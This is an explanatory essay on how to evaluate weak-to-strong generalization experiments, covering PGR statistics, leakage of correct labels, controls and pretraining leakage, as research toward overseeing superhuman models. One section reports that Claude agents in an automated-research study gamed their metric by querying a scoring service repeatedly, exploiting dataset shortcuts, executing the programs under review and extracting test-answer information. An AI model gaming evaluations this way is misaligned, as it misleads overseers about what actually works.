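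*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) has a gap small enough for this to matter. On 500 mathematics problems, its supervisor scored 11.4% and its ceiling 19.6%, which leaves 8.2 points. Suppose a student solves 77 of the 500, or 15.4%. Then:

1. PGR is (15.4 − 11.4)/8.2, or 0.49.
2. The standard error of a score of 15.4% on 500 questions is about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval runs about 3.2 points either way, from 12.2% to 18.6%.
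3. Dividing by the gap turns this into a PGR of anywhere from 0.10 to 0.87, even if the supervisor's and ceiling's scores are exact.

The paper notes this problem and repeats the evaluation on 5,000 questions, where the gap is 10.8 points. For a student that closes half the gap, the PGR interval would then be only about ±0.09. PGR values were slightly lower on the larger test, but the paper's conclusions held. Since all the models answer the same questions, a better way to estimate the interval is to resample the questions many times, recompute every score each time, and measure how much PGR varies. This captures only the variation from the choice of test questions, so it is also important to repeat the training. Hase and colleagues combined resampling with five random selections of training data.

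The ceiling is also a trained model, and researchers can train it badly. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) found that the supervisor beat the ceiling on some datasets, and rightly left PGR blank in those cases. If the supervisor scores 90, the ceiling 89 and the student 88, the formula gives a PGR of 2 even though the student scored lowest. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, two of the paper's ceilings were 7.4% and 12.6%, so a student with a PGR of 1 would still have failed most of the test.

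The training method also affects the ceiling. On a subset of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, fine-tuning on correct labels gave an average accuracy of 82%, while training only a simple classifier on the frozen model's internal activations gave 72%. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 72%, PGR is 0.55 with the 82% ceiling and 1.0 with the 72% ceiling. The ceiling model should therefore be trained in the same way as the student, except for the source of its labels. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modelling students an extra round of training on the text of conversations, they gave it to the ceiling models as well. PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, which they could not have established using the old ceiling.

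Some students beat a properly trained ceiling. In *Trust Functions*, students trained only on the weak labels that a second model judged trustworthy sometimes outperformed students trained on correct labels. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) allows for the same outcome with a ceiling trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing good examples can matter as much as having correct labels for all of them, and supposedly correct labels may contain errors. Hase and colleagues simulated such errors and found that easy questions with 10% of their labels wrong could be better training data for a hard test than hard questions with 20% wrong. So a PGR above 1 is not necessarily a mistake, but it does show that the ceiling was not the student's limit.

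If a paper never measured a ceiling, the other three scores can still show whether supervision helped, but not how much of the student's ability it left unused.

**Choosing the best run.** Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. That adds 0.15 to PGR when the gap is 10 points and 0.3 when it is 5. Wen and colleagues' agents picked the best seeds by their test scores. Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping each student at its best point according to the correct labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels.

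All three scores have to come from the same questions, with the same prompt and the same scoring. In the mathematics example, the supervisor scored 11.4% on the 500 questions but 9.3% on the 5,000. Using the supervisor's score from the 5,000 questions and the other two scores from the 500 would raise PGR from 0.49 to 0.59 with no change in any model. This mistake is easy to make when copying the supervisor's score from an earlier publication.

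With several supervisors, an average PGR can also hide a student that is worse than one of them. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* calculates PGR against each supervisor and takes the average. Suppose two supervisors score 50 and 70, the student scores 68 and the ceiling is 80. The PGRs are 0.6 and −0.2, so the average is 0.2, even though the student scores below the second supervisor. The student should have to beat its best supervisor.

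### Pass, partial pass or fail

The comparison with the starting student comes from Hase and colleagues, but where to draw the lines is a matter of judgment. A reasonable rule is:

| Verdict | What the scores show |
|---|---|
| Pass | The student beats both its supervisor and the starting student by more than the measurement error. |
| Partial pass | The student clearly beats its supervisor, but the starting score is missing or too close to the final score to tell them apart. |
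| Fail | The student does not clearly beat its supervisor, or it ends clearly below its own starting score. |

The rule applies to results averaged over runs on a common test, without using ground truth to select runs. A pass should be reported with SGR to show how much of the available improvement the supervision achieved.

By this rule, the student that rose from 60 to 62 gets a partial pass on a 500-question test, where the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two scores are independent. On a 10,000-question test, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the same student passes, with an SGR of 0.2. The Qwen student that fell from 32.3 to 17.8 fails, even though it beat its supervisor. Its failure counts against plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's outputs, but the pair of models might still be a good testbed for another method.

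## Checking where the information about the task comes from

A student can beat both its supervisor and its own starting score even if the supervisor contributed very little. For example, the researchers may have trained twenty versions of the student and used the correct answers to choose one, or first trained the student on thousands of responses written by a stronger model. Either could raise PGR substantially. People overseeing a superhuman model would have neither the correct answers nor a stronger model's responses, so a gain that depends on such help is weak evidence of what they could achieve.

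Ansh's basic rule is that researchers may train the weak model on some correct labels, because it stands in for a person who already has some grasp of the task, but may not train any other model on correct labels for the same kind of question. Burns and colleagues' setup follows this rule except for the ceiling model, which exists only for comparison.

This rule is too narrow. It restricts training, but correct labels also influence a student if researchers use them to decide when to stop training. Information other than labels, such as the wording of a prompt, can also reveal the task to the student. The rule should therefore cover all target information, meaning any information about what the intended task is or which outputs are correct. The single-source requirement is that target information reaches the student only through the supervisor.

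### Specifying the task and being able to do it

The requirement doesn't limit how capable the student can be. Given a science question and a candidate answer, a large pretrained model may be able to judge whether the answer is true, whether most people would believe it, or whether it is well written. But it has no information in advance about which judgement the researchers want. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time can supply that information if its labels match "true" better than they match the alternatives. The student then answers the hard questions from its own knowledge. People overseeing a superhuman model would likewise specify the task and rely on the model to do work they could not do themselves.

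Overlap density, one of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found, comes close to this division. It checks whether examples that the student represents similarly also have the same weak label. It then keeps the half of the examples that score best on this and a few related measures, and fine-tunes the student on them. Every label comes from the supervisor, and the method uses the student's own representations to help choose which labels to trust. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences.

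*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* explores the possibility that a supervisor also teaches the student some facts. These facts satisfy the requirement because they come through the supervisor, but they weaken a claim that the supervisor elicited knowledge the student already had. People will also probably have fewer facts to teach a superhuman model than a fine-tuned small model has to teach a student today.

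Very little information can be enough to specify a task. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, begins by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the student's internal activations. The probe is trained without labels to find a direction that separates true from false, so it may find the boundary without identifying which side is true. The method then picks the orientation that agrees with most of the weak labels. If the probe separates 85% of examples correctly, the right orientation scores 85% and the wrong one 15%, so this one binary choice changes accuracy by 70 percentage points. An experimenter therefore can't dismiss a channel just because it carries little information.

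### Imagining a different answer key

A result about random rewards suggests a way to look for such channels. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, assigned the rewards by a kind of coin toss, independently of the answers. They prove that the rewards then carry no information about correctness:

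$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

Here R is the reward at step t, C is whether the model's answer was correct, H is the training so far and X is the question. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other. They also prove that if every other training decision is independent of the correctness checker, replacing the checker would not change the probability of any training outcome.

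The same idea works as a thought experiment for weak supervision, in which the questions and the supervisor's labels stay fixed but the answer key is replaced with a different one. If the researchers trained the student on the supervisor's labels for a fixed number of steps, it would come out the same. But it might change if they kept the run with the highest test accuracy, because a different run could have scored highest under the new key.

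Mao and colleagues' results show how much this choice can matter. In one set of 16 runs on arithmetic problems, a model that started at 13.5% accuracy reached 80% in its best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The coin tosses gave the model no information about which answers were right. Picking the best run, however, would have required the answer key, so the average is the fair measure of what the training did.

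This thought experiment doesn't cover clues in the questions themselves. If the longer answer in a dataset is usually the correct one, a student can exploit that pattern no matter what answer key the researchers have. So a reader also has to check each of the experiment's materials.

### Channels to look for

| Channel | What it can tell the student | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, stopping or choosing runs by correct labels | Which version of the student is right most often | Use held-out labels from the supervisor |
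| A stronger model that filters the supervisor's labels | Which labels to ignore | Filter with the supervisor or the student |
| Instruction tuning before the experiment | What people usually want from an answer | Start from a base model |
| Candidate answers or training text from stronger models | What a good answer looks like | Collect text from weaker models |
| Assumed class balance | How many answers to accept | Estimate it from the supervisor's labels |
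| The wording of the prompt | What the task is | Use the same prompt in every control |
| Program execution | Whether the code works | Prohibit it, or give it to the supervisor |
| Dataset shortcuts | Which answers are likely to be right | Test the method on newly built datasets |

Pretraining is a further channel, and a big enough one to need a separate check.

An experiment can be valid even if it uses some extra sources of information, because people overseeing a superhuman model would still have correct answers to many easier questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests one variant in which the student has two outputs. One learns from the weak labels. The other learns to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question, using correct labels for ARC, a separate set of science questions. This arguably complies with Ansh's rule, which concerns labels for the same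 kind of question, and it resembles something people could do. But such an experiment tests weak labels plus correct labels from elsewhere. The experimenter should describe it that way and measure how well the student does with the ARC labels alone.

### Correct labels used for tuning

Researchers often hold correct labels out of training but still use them to make decisions about training, such as when to stop. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, choosing the stopping point this way added between 5 and 15 percentage points of PGR.

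In their main language experiments, Burns and colleagues used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, which is legitimate because people overseeing a superhuman model would have such labels too. With a large gap between supervisor and student, stopping on correct rather than weak labels added 15 points under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the added loss term. A comparison between two methods can therefore be unfair even when both use the same correct labels for stopping.

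Correct labels used for tuning can account for nearly all of a method's apparent success. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found this in *Weaker Than You Think*, a study of weakly supervised learning. In this older field, researchers train models on weak labels, which are cheap, error-prone labels from sources such as keyword rules. The study tested five methods on eight language datasets. When the researchers used correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, every method beat the weak labels. When they used weak labels for these choices instead, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

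They then trained models directly on the correct labels that the other methods had used only for tuning. This simple approach outperformed the sophisticated methods in almost every case, and on most of the datasets it needed only about ten examples per class. On OntoNotes, a dataset for recognizing names in text, 400 correctly labelled sentences were enough to beat one of the best methods, which had trained on a set more than 250 times as large.

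These results do not carry over completely, because Zhu and colleagues used a much smaller model, and Burns and colleagues' students recovered about half the gap on language tasks when the researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training. But the results suggest a sensible standard, which *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) applies to weak supervision generally. A weakly supervised model, which may also train on the validation labels afterwards, must beat a model trained on those labels alone by a significant margin for the weak supervision to count as useful. So if researchers used 200 correct labels to tune a weak-to-strong method, they should also train a separate copy of the student on only those 200. If that copy does as well, the weak labels added nothing.

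### Filters and text from stronger models

A filter can supply target information without supplying a single label. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and a stronger model, which is right on 90%, discards every label it disagrees with. If their errors are unrelated:

1. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.9, or 63% of questions.
2. Both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.
3. The filter therefore keeps 66% of the labels, and 63/66 of those, about 95%, are correct.

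After filtering, the student trains on labels that are almost all correct, even though they all came from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. If the filter is the student before training, the extra accuracy comes from the student's own ability, which the requirement allows. If the filter is a third model that learned from correct labels, that model is a second, strong supervisor.

Text can carry information in a similar way. For example, extra training on the text of ChatGPT conversations helped Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling students. That text included the responses people had ranked worst but not the rankings, so in principle it contained no information about which responses people preferred.

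However, people or stronger models may have written some of the responses. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak information much as pretraining does, and propose collecting responses only from weaker models in future. A student trained on many such responses may learn to predict good answers better than bad ones, which would help it rank them. The improvement also appeared when the supervisors received the same extra training, so it did not depend on training only the student on the text. But this result doesn't show whether the text would have helped as much if weaker models had written all of it.

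The origin of public training data is even easier to overlook. *Athanor* (2026) describes how four AI agents trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to roughly the level of its developer's own instruction-tuned version. The agents did this "without a teacher model", but stronger models had generated much of the public data they used. *Athanor* discloses this and does not claim to study oversight. In a weak-to-strong experiment, though, it would be misleading to say that the student had no stronger teacher if it had trained on such data. Earlier instruction tuning raises the same problem, since it may have taught the student what people want before the weak supervisor provided any labels.

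### Assumed balance and the wording of the prompt

Knowing how many answers are correct can help a student a lot, even if it doesn't know which ones. Suppose 50 of 100 candidate answers are correct, and a student accepts those 50 plus 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 80%. If the student is more confident about the correct answers than the wrong ones, telling it to accept only the 50 it is most confident about raises its accuracy to 100%.

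Burns and colleagues used correct labels to balance their datasets, and the loss term they added assumes the classes are balanced. Balancing had little or no effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but made a significant difference in a few settings. When the classes are unbalanced, they recommend estimating the proportion of each class from the weak model's predictions, which would mean this information again comes from the supervisor.

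People reviewing code for backdoors would not know what proportion of the programs had one. If 2 programs in 100 had a backdoor, a method that marked half the programs as dangerous would raise at least 48 false alarms. An experimenter can test how much a method relies on balanced data by running it on data where, say, 10% of the answers are correct.

Instructions are harder to classify. Mao and colleagues replaced the question in each training prompt with random tokens, the units of text that a model reads. In one version they kept an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a certain format. In the other, they made the whole prompt random. The rewards were random in both. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best run with the instruction. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout.

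The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so it overstates the typical gain, but none of a comparable number of runs without the instruction came close to it. Three lines of instruction seem to have given the model enough information about the task for training to bring out some ability, even though there was no problem to solve and no useful feedback.

An experiment can include a prompt and still be realistic, because people can also give instructions to a superhuman model. But it is misleading for researchers who know exactly what the test measures to write a detailed prompt and then attribute the result to the weak labels. They should treat the prompt as part of the supervision and measure how well the model performs with the prompt but without the labels.

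### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues' study at Anthropic gives the most thorough demonstration of how many channels for information about the task an experiment can contain, because its agents earned a higher score for finding them. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings to raise PGR. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been instruction-tuned.

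All three testbeds asked for a choice between two labels, and each had a second test set that differed from the training data:

| Testbed | What the student judges | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two responses is better | Two other preference benchmarks |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is right | Competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Whether a program is right | Harder programming problems |

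Two of the researchers tuned four earlier methods by hand and reached a best PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, an unsupervised method that used the student's own untrained predictions, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

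The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. But the agents could submit predictions to a scoring service without limit, and each time they received a PGR computed from those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions helped little unless the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore partly a result of using the correct labels to search for a method, even if the winning method never trained on them.

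Testing the methods on other tasks is a better check. The researchers took two methods the agents had found on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the predictions the student made before training, and those were much poorer for code.

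That failure makes sense if the student was supplying most of the information. The method that Wen and colleagues tried at production scale makes the point clearer. It treats the student's initial preference as a prior, treats the supervisor's label as noisy evidence, and combines them using Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{student's odds} \times \frac{P(\text{supervisor's label if A is better})}{P(\text{supervisor's label if B is better})}$$

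Suppose the student gives response A a 90% chance of being better, or odds of 9 to 1. The supervisor, which is right 65% of the time, prefers B. This lowers the odds to 9 × 0.35/0.65, or about 4.8 to 1, so the student trains on a label that still gives A an 83% chance of being better. If the supervisor were right only half the time, the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

This method brought no clear gain in the production-scale trial, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as the student and a different set of helpfulness comparisons. Wen and colleagues think the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. One trial of one method is not enough to show whether such methods scale, but it suggests that this method needs a student whose own preferences are informative,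 as well as a supervisor.

On mathematics and code, the agents also found ways to score well that used neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. Some exploited regularities in how the researchers had assembled the problems and candidate answers. On the code testbed, agents ran the programs under review, which largely revealed whether they worked. Some also obtained information about the correct test answers from the scoring service. The researchers had put substantial effort into preventing such shortcuts, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty. They disqualified the entries they caught. For the main search, they used chat preferences, which proved harder to exploit.

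Testing on harder mathematics and code problems did not expose the shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these problems, presumably because the same patterns appeared there. Harder problems are therefore a poor substitute for an entirely new dataset. Running programs is slightly different, because human overseers could do that too. But if running a program shows whether it is correct, people don't need a student's judgment, and the task no longer represents one they cannot evaluate.

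### Controls

Readers can't be sure they have thought of every channel. Wen and colleagues designed their testbeds to resist exploitation and still missed several. Controls help because they measure the supervisor's contribution without anyone having to identify the other sources. There are three main controls, and each should use the same prompt, data, tuning effort and number of runs as the real experiment.

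1. **Shuffled labels.** Reassign the supervisor's labels to questions at random. This preserves the format of the labels and the proportion of each answer, but removes the connection between a label and its question.
2. **No supervisor.** Remove the labels and keep everything else that can still run, including training on unlabelled text or on the student's own predictions.
3. **A different supervisor.** Use one with a different goal, such as a preference for short responses instead of accurate ones.

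A student might start at 60%, reach 75% under weak supervision and have a ceiling of 80%. Its SGR, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved, is 15/20, or 0.75. If the same student reaches 58% with shuffled labels and 72% with no supervisor, the supervisor's labels accounted for only 3 of the 15 points, and other parts of the method produced the remaining 12. If the experimenter had run only the shuffled control, the labels would have appeared to account for 17 points, because training on shuffled labels itself lowered the student's performance.

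The shuffling has to come before any step that filters or corrects the labels, and it has to include the weak labels used to decide when to stop training. Otherwise the weak supervisor's real judgments may still affect the student. Several different shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle may help or hurt the student by chance.

This control is needed because a meaningless signal can improve a model. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2026 paper, found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), these gains mostly did not transfer to the Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and they largely vanished on a newer set of problems. The competing explanations are a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies the model's existing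 habits, earlier exposure to the benchmark, and the model's general strength. Mao and colleagues add that the effect appears in OLMo-2 at certain points during its development and varies widely from run to run. Since nobody can yet predict which models will respond, the experimenter has to run the control on the specific student being studied.

The third control tests whether the supervisor specified the task. If one supervisor prefers accurate responses and another prefers short ones, their students should disagree when a short response is inaccurate. If both students choose the accurate response, they learned the task from somewhere else.

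Replacing the supervisor with a better or worse one that has the same goal provides weaker evidence. Burns and colleagues' students did better with better supervisors, which shows that the labels mattered. But a better supervisor might improve the student by teaching it more facts or by making fewer mistakes for it to copy. Swapping supervisors is still worth doing with several models, because it can show whether a result depends on one unusual pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* paired four supervisors with three students, which allows this check.

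An experiment passes this check if the student does clearly better with the supervisor's real labels than with shuffled labels or no supervisor, and if no correct labels guided the student's training or selection. If information about the task also reaches the student through another channel whose effect is unmeasured, the result is a partial pass at best. If the student does just as well with shuffled labels, the experiment fails as evidence about weak supervision, whatever its PGR.

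### When a method with no supervisor does as well

The hardest result to interpret is one where removing the supervisor makes no difference. The experiment then fails to show that weak supervision elicited the ability. But someone who wants any method that works without correct labels might reasonably call it a success, since it would be even better if people could get a superhuman model to do what they wanted without labelling anything. Ansh recommends trying whatever performs best when the correct answers are unavailable, and Wen and colleagues deliberately included unsupervised methods.

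An experimenter should check that a method described as unsupervised really had no supervisor. A probe that finds the boundary between true and false needs something to determine which side is true. If the researchers chose the side by looking at test accuracy, they supplied the missing information themselves. Without this help, the probe would label the sides the wrong way round about half the time. An instruction such as "choose the more helpful response" is also supervision, and may be all the task requires.

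If the method survives that scrutiny, it may still have succeeded because the intended task was the most obvious thing to do with the data. That would be encouraging, because Burns and colleagues' plan depends on the concepts people care about coming naturally to a model. But with a superhuman model, the most obvious concept might be what a person would say, which would agree with the truth on everything people could check. An experiment with only one plausible interpretation does not show whether a method would choose correctly between two. Researchers have begun to stress-test unsupervised methods on this kind of problem.

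A better experiment would use data with at least two sensible goals, each within the student's ability, and a prompt that does not reveal which one is intended. For example, accuracy and brevity might favour different responses in 40% of pairs of chat responses. A method with no supervisor has to give the same answers whichever goal is intended. It can be right for both goals on the 60% of pairs where the goals agree, but on the other 40% each answer is right for only one, so its accuracy averaged over the two goals is at most 60% + 40%/2, or 80%. If students trained by two weak supervisors, one for each goal, average 88%, at least 8 points must have come from the supervisors.

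## Checking for leakage from pretraining

Even if an experimenter withholds every correct label, the student may already have seen many of them during pretraining. A large language model is pretrained on much of the public web, which includes many good answers to questions. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their GPT-4 models had seen science questions similar to those in SciQ in some form. They call this problem pretraining leakage, meaning that the student has already seen performance at the level the experiment tries to elicit.

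A superhuman model's pretraining data may contain no examples of its most important abilities, because nobody has ever performed at that level. The model may have learned these abilities through reinforcement learning, or while learning to predict its data. Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent. If latent abilities are harder to elicit than those demonstrated in pretraining data, today's experiments make weak supervision look more effective than it will be for superhuman models.

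### Why a demonstrated ability might be easier to elicit

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in a likely way. A model pretrained on thousands of correct answers to science questions can produce another one the same way, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which kind of text to produce, out of those the model has already learned.

Pretraining text doesn't demonstrate a latent superhuman ability. Suppose a model was trained on millions of laboratory records and, by learning to predict how each one ends, became better than any scientist at recognizing which experiments will fail. No document in its data contains forecasts that good. If someone asks it whether an experiment will fail, the most likely continuation is a forecast only as good as a scientist's, and the model may not give its better one.

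Burns and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and they did not compare how easily the two kinds of ability can be elicited from the same model. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work best on tasks that resemble the model's pretraining data. If they are right, an easily checked warning sign is a student that gets close to its ceiling with a bare prompt and no labels. This isn't proof of leakage, since a capable model can also follow instructions for an unfamiliar task.

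### The AlexNet and DINO experiment

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment with images instead of text to remove the leakage. The task was to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into its categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so their pretraining included no photographs paired with categories.

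AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers froze each student network and trained a linear probe on its internal features to predict AlexNet's labels. They then tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs.

| Student | Supervisor | Student after weak supervision | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

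For the second student, the calculation is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} = 0.415$$

The better student has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. Both students beat AlexNet by more than 4 points, well beyond the sampling error of about 1 point on 10,000 photographs. They also easily pass the comparison with the starting student, because a DINO network has no way to output a category before the probe is trained, so prompting it could not have produced these scores.

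The experiment shows that a weak supervisor can elicit an ability the student never saw anyone use. PGR was also in the same range as with plain fine-tuning on the language tasks. These results are evidence that leakage doesn't explain the whole weak-to-strong effect. But we can't use them to estimate how much leakage inflated the language results, because the models, tasks and training all differ.

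Several differences from superhuman oversight remain. People made the ImageNet labels and can check most of them at a glance, so the task is at human level. The student only chooses among fixed categories and generates nothing. A linear probe also tests only whether the categories are easy to read from the network's features, and getting a model to act on what it knows is much harder. Some human guidance probably remained, because DINO learned from ImageNet's photographs without their labels, and people had collected those photographs category by category.

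### What happens when researchers vary pretraining

Removing labels from pretraining is one thing, but removing pretraining altogether seems to remove the effect. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this first in a mathematical model. Each input is a long list of numbers, **x**, and the correct label depends on it through a single hidden direction, **v**\*. The supervisor has the wrong direction but is otherwise the same:

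$$y_{\text{correct}} = f(\mathbf{v}_*\cdot\mathbf{x}) \qquad\qquad y_{\text{weak}} = f(\mathbf{v}_{\text{weak}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The student has to find a direction close to **v**\* while training on the supervisor's labels. An overlap of 1 with **v**\* means a direction is exactly right, and 0 means it is useless. A student that starts in a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.07 when d is 200. For a class of hard functions f, such a student learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if the labels are correct.

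Yao and colleagues model pretraining as a search for the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to **v**\*, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth more strongly than the supervisor's errors pull it away. The student improves at first, then stalls at a level that depends on how biased the supervisor is.

The simulations had 200 dimensions and a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5. A student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or more ended up well ahead of it. But comparing these stronger students with their own starting scores shows that they were already ahead of the supervisor before any supervision. Measured by distance from **v**\*, which is √(2 − 2 × overlap), the supervisor is at 1.0 and a student with an overlap of 0.7 starts at about 0.77.

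A further simulation is more convincing. The pretraining direction had an overlap of only 0.4 with the truth, so the student started out worse than its supervisor, but it still finished ahead with the right learning rate. Pretraining therefore has to give the student a good enough starting point to improve from, but the student can start out behind its supervisor.

Yao and colleagues then turned to real language models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had saved checkpoints, or copies of the models, throughout pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The task was to pick the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. Each student made one training pass through 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons, and the researchers averaged the results over five random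 seeds.

The earliest students failed to outperform their supervisors. Later students outperformed them, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. With Pythia, the failures covered roughly the first 15 checkpoints but only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. The better a linear probe could read the correct answer from a checkpoint's activations, the better that checkpoint tended to do later under weak supervision. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe performance explained about 90% of the variation in students' success (R² ≈ 0.90), and across the experiments it predicted success better than pretraining loss did.

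This is good evidence that a student needs a fair amount of pretraining. We can conclude little about leakage from it, because the later checkpoints were trained on more text of the same kind. An early checkpoint was trained on fewer helpful responses, but also on less English. Separating the effect of leakage from the effect of more pretraining would require pretraining two models on equal amounts of text and leaving examples of the task out of one model's data.

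Comparing only two checkpoints would also be risky. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo3-32B arithmetic problems after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The model could do the sum or continue the pattern with 4. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The effects of fine-tuning also swung between neighbouring checkpoints. The broad trend in Yao and colleagues' results is safer because it covers hundreds of checkpoints.

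### What the student has to know beforehand

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a more precise account of what pretraining might contribute. It starts from Burns and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model's activations, but 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had somehow made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations.

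In the paper's theoretical model, the student starts out knowing a small subspace that contains the direction it needs, but not the direction itself. The paper proves that training on the supervisor's outputs then finds the direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the subspace, s, rather than the full number of dimensions, d. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the student needs s^1.5 examples, whereas a learner with no knowledge of the subspace needs at least d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, the student needs 1,000 examples and the other learner needs at least 10,000.

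The paper tests this only on synthetic data. It also doesn't guarantee that the student's direction will be more accurate than the supervisor's, because the supervisor's error limits the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. The paper does show how weak labels could bring out an ability the student only partly had.

*A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) also proves that eliciting latent knowledge from a pretrained model can produce the effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that a student can beat its teacher if its pretrained features suit the task, but that when the teacher is optimally tuned, a student with poor enough features never does.

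In some mathematical settings, a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining, for example because the student can represent patterns that the supervisor can't. Yao and colleagues list several theoretical papers that show this, but they restrict their own claim to language models, where pretraining does seem to be what makes weak supervision work.

### A narrower criterion

Pretraining leakage makes a result less relevant to superhuman oversight, but an experimenter can't fix this by using a student whose pretraining had nothing to do with the task. There would be nothing to elicit from such a student, so the experiment would lose the effect it was meant to study.

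It may be impossible to require that a task be unrelated to pretraining. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of a small language model on synthetic tasks and tested them on longer inputs than they had trained on. Checkpoints with more natural-language pretraining did better on the longer inputs, although the tasks had little structural resemblance to natural language. If ordinary text helps with tasks like these, few tasks are unrelated to pretraining.

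A better rule is that the pretraining data must not contain examples of performance at the level the experiment is meant to elicit. The data may cover the subject, the format of the questions and worse attempts at the same task. This rule fits the problem that Burns and colleagues describe, because a superhuman model will also have been trained on a great deal of text about medicine, programming and honesty, but not on answers to medical questions that are better than any doctor could give.

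The DINO networks satisfy this rule, since they learned a lot about images without being given any class labels. So do the students in Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, which were pretrained on inputs without labels. In both cases, pretraining made the student useful even though it contained no examples of the task done well. Pretraining can therefore be relevant to a task without leakage, at least in simple settings.

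The rule also suggests a measurement. Take a board game in which the supervisor has a rating of 1200, the best games in the student's pretraining data are at 1500, and the ceiling is 2000. A student that reaches 1450 after weak supervision has a PGR of 250/800, or 0.31, but it has not gone beyond what it saw. A student that reaches 1700 has a PGR of 0.63, and it has covered part of the range above the data:

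$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{best in data}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{best in data}} = \frac{1700 - 1500}{2000 - 1500} = 0.4$$

The second number is more relevant to superhuman oversight. If the best performance in the data is at or above the ceiling, there is no such range to measure, and the experiment cannot test the elicitation of latent abilities.

It can be difficult to decide what counts as the best performance in the data. *Transcendence* (2024) argues that a generative model can outperform the experts who produced its training data. One simple way is by learning their consensus. If eleven people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. A model that learned to give the most common answer would score 92% even though no one in its training data was that accurate. Beating every individual in the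 data is therefore weak evidence of a latent ability. The student should also beat the consensus, because a language model tends to give the most common answer.

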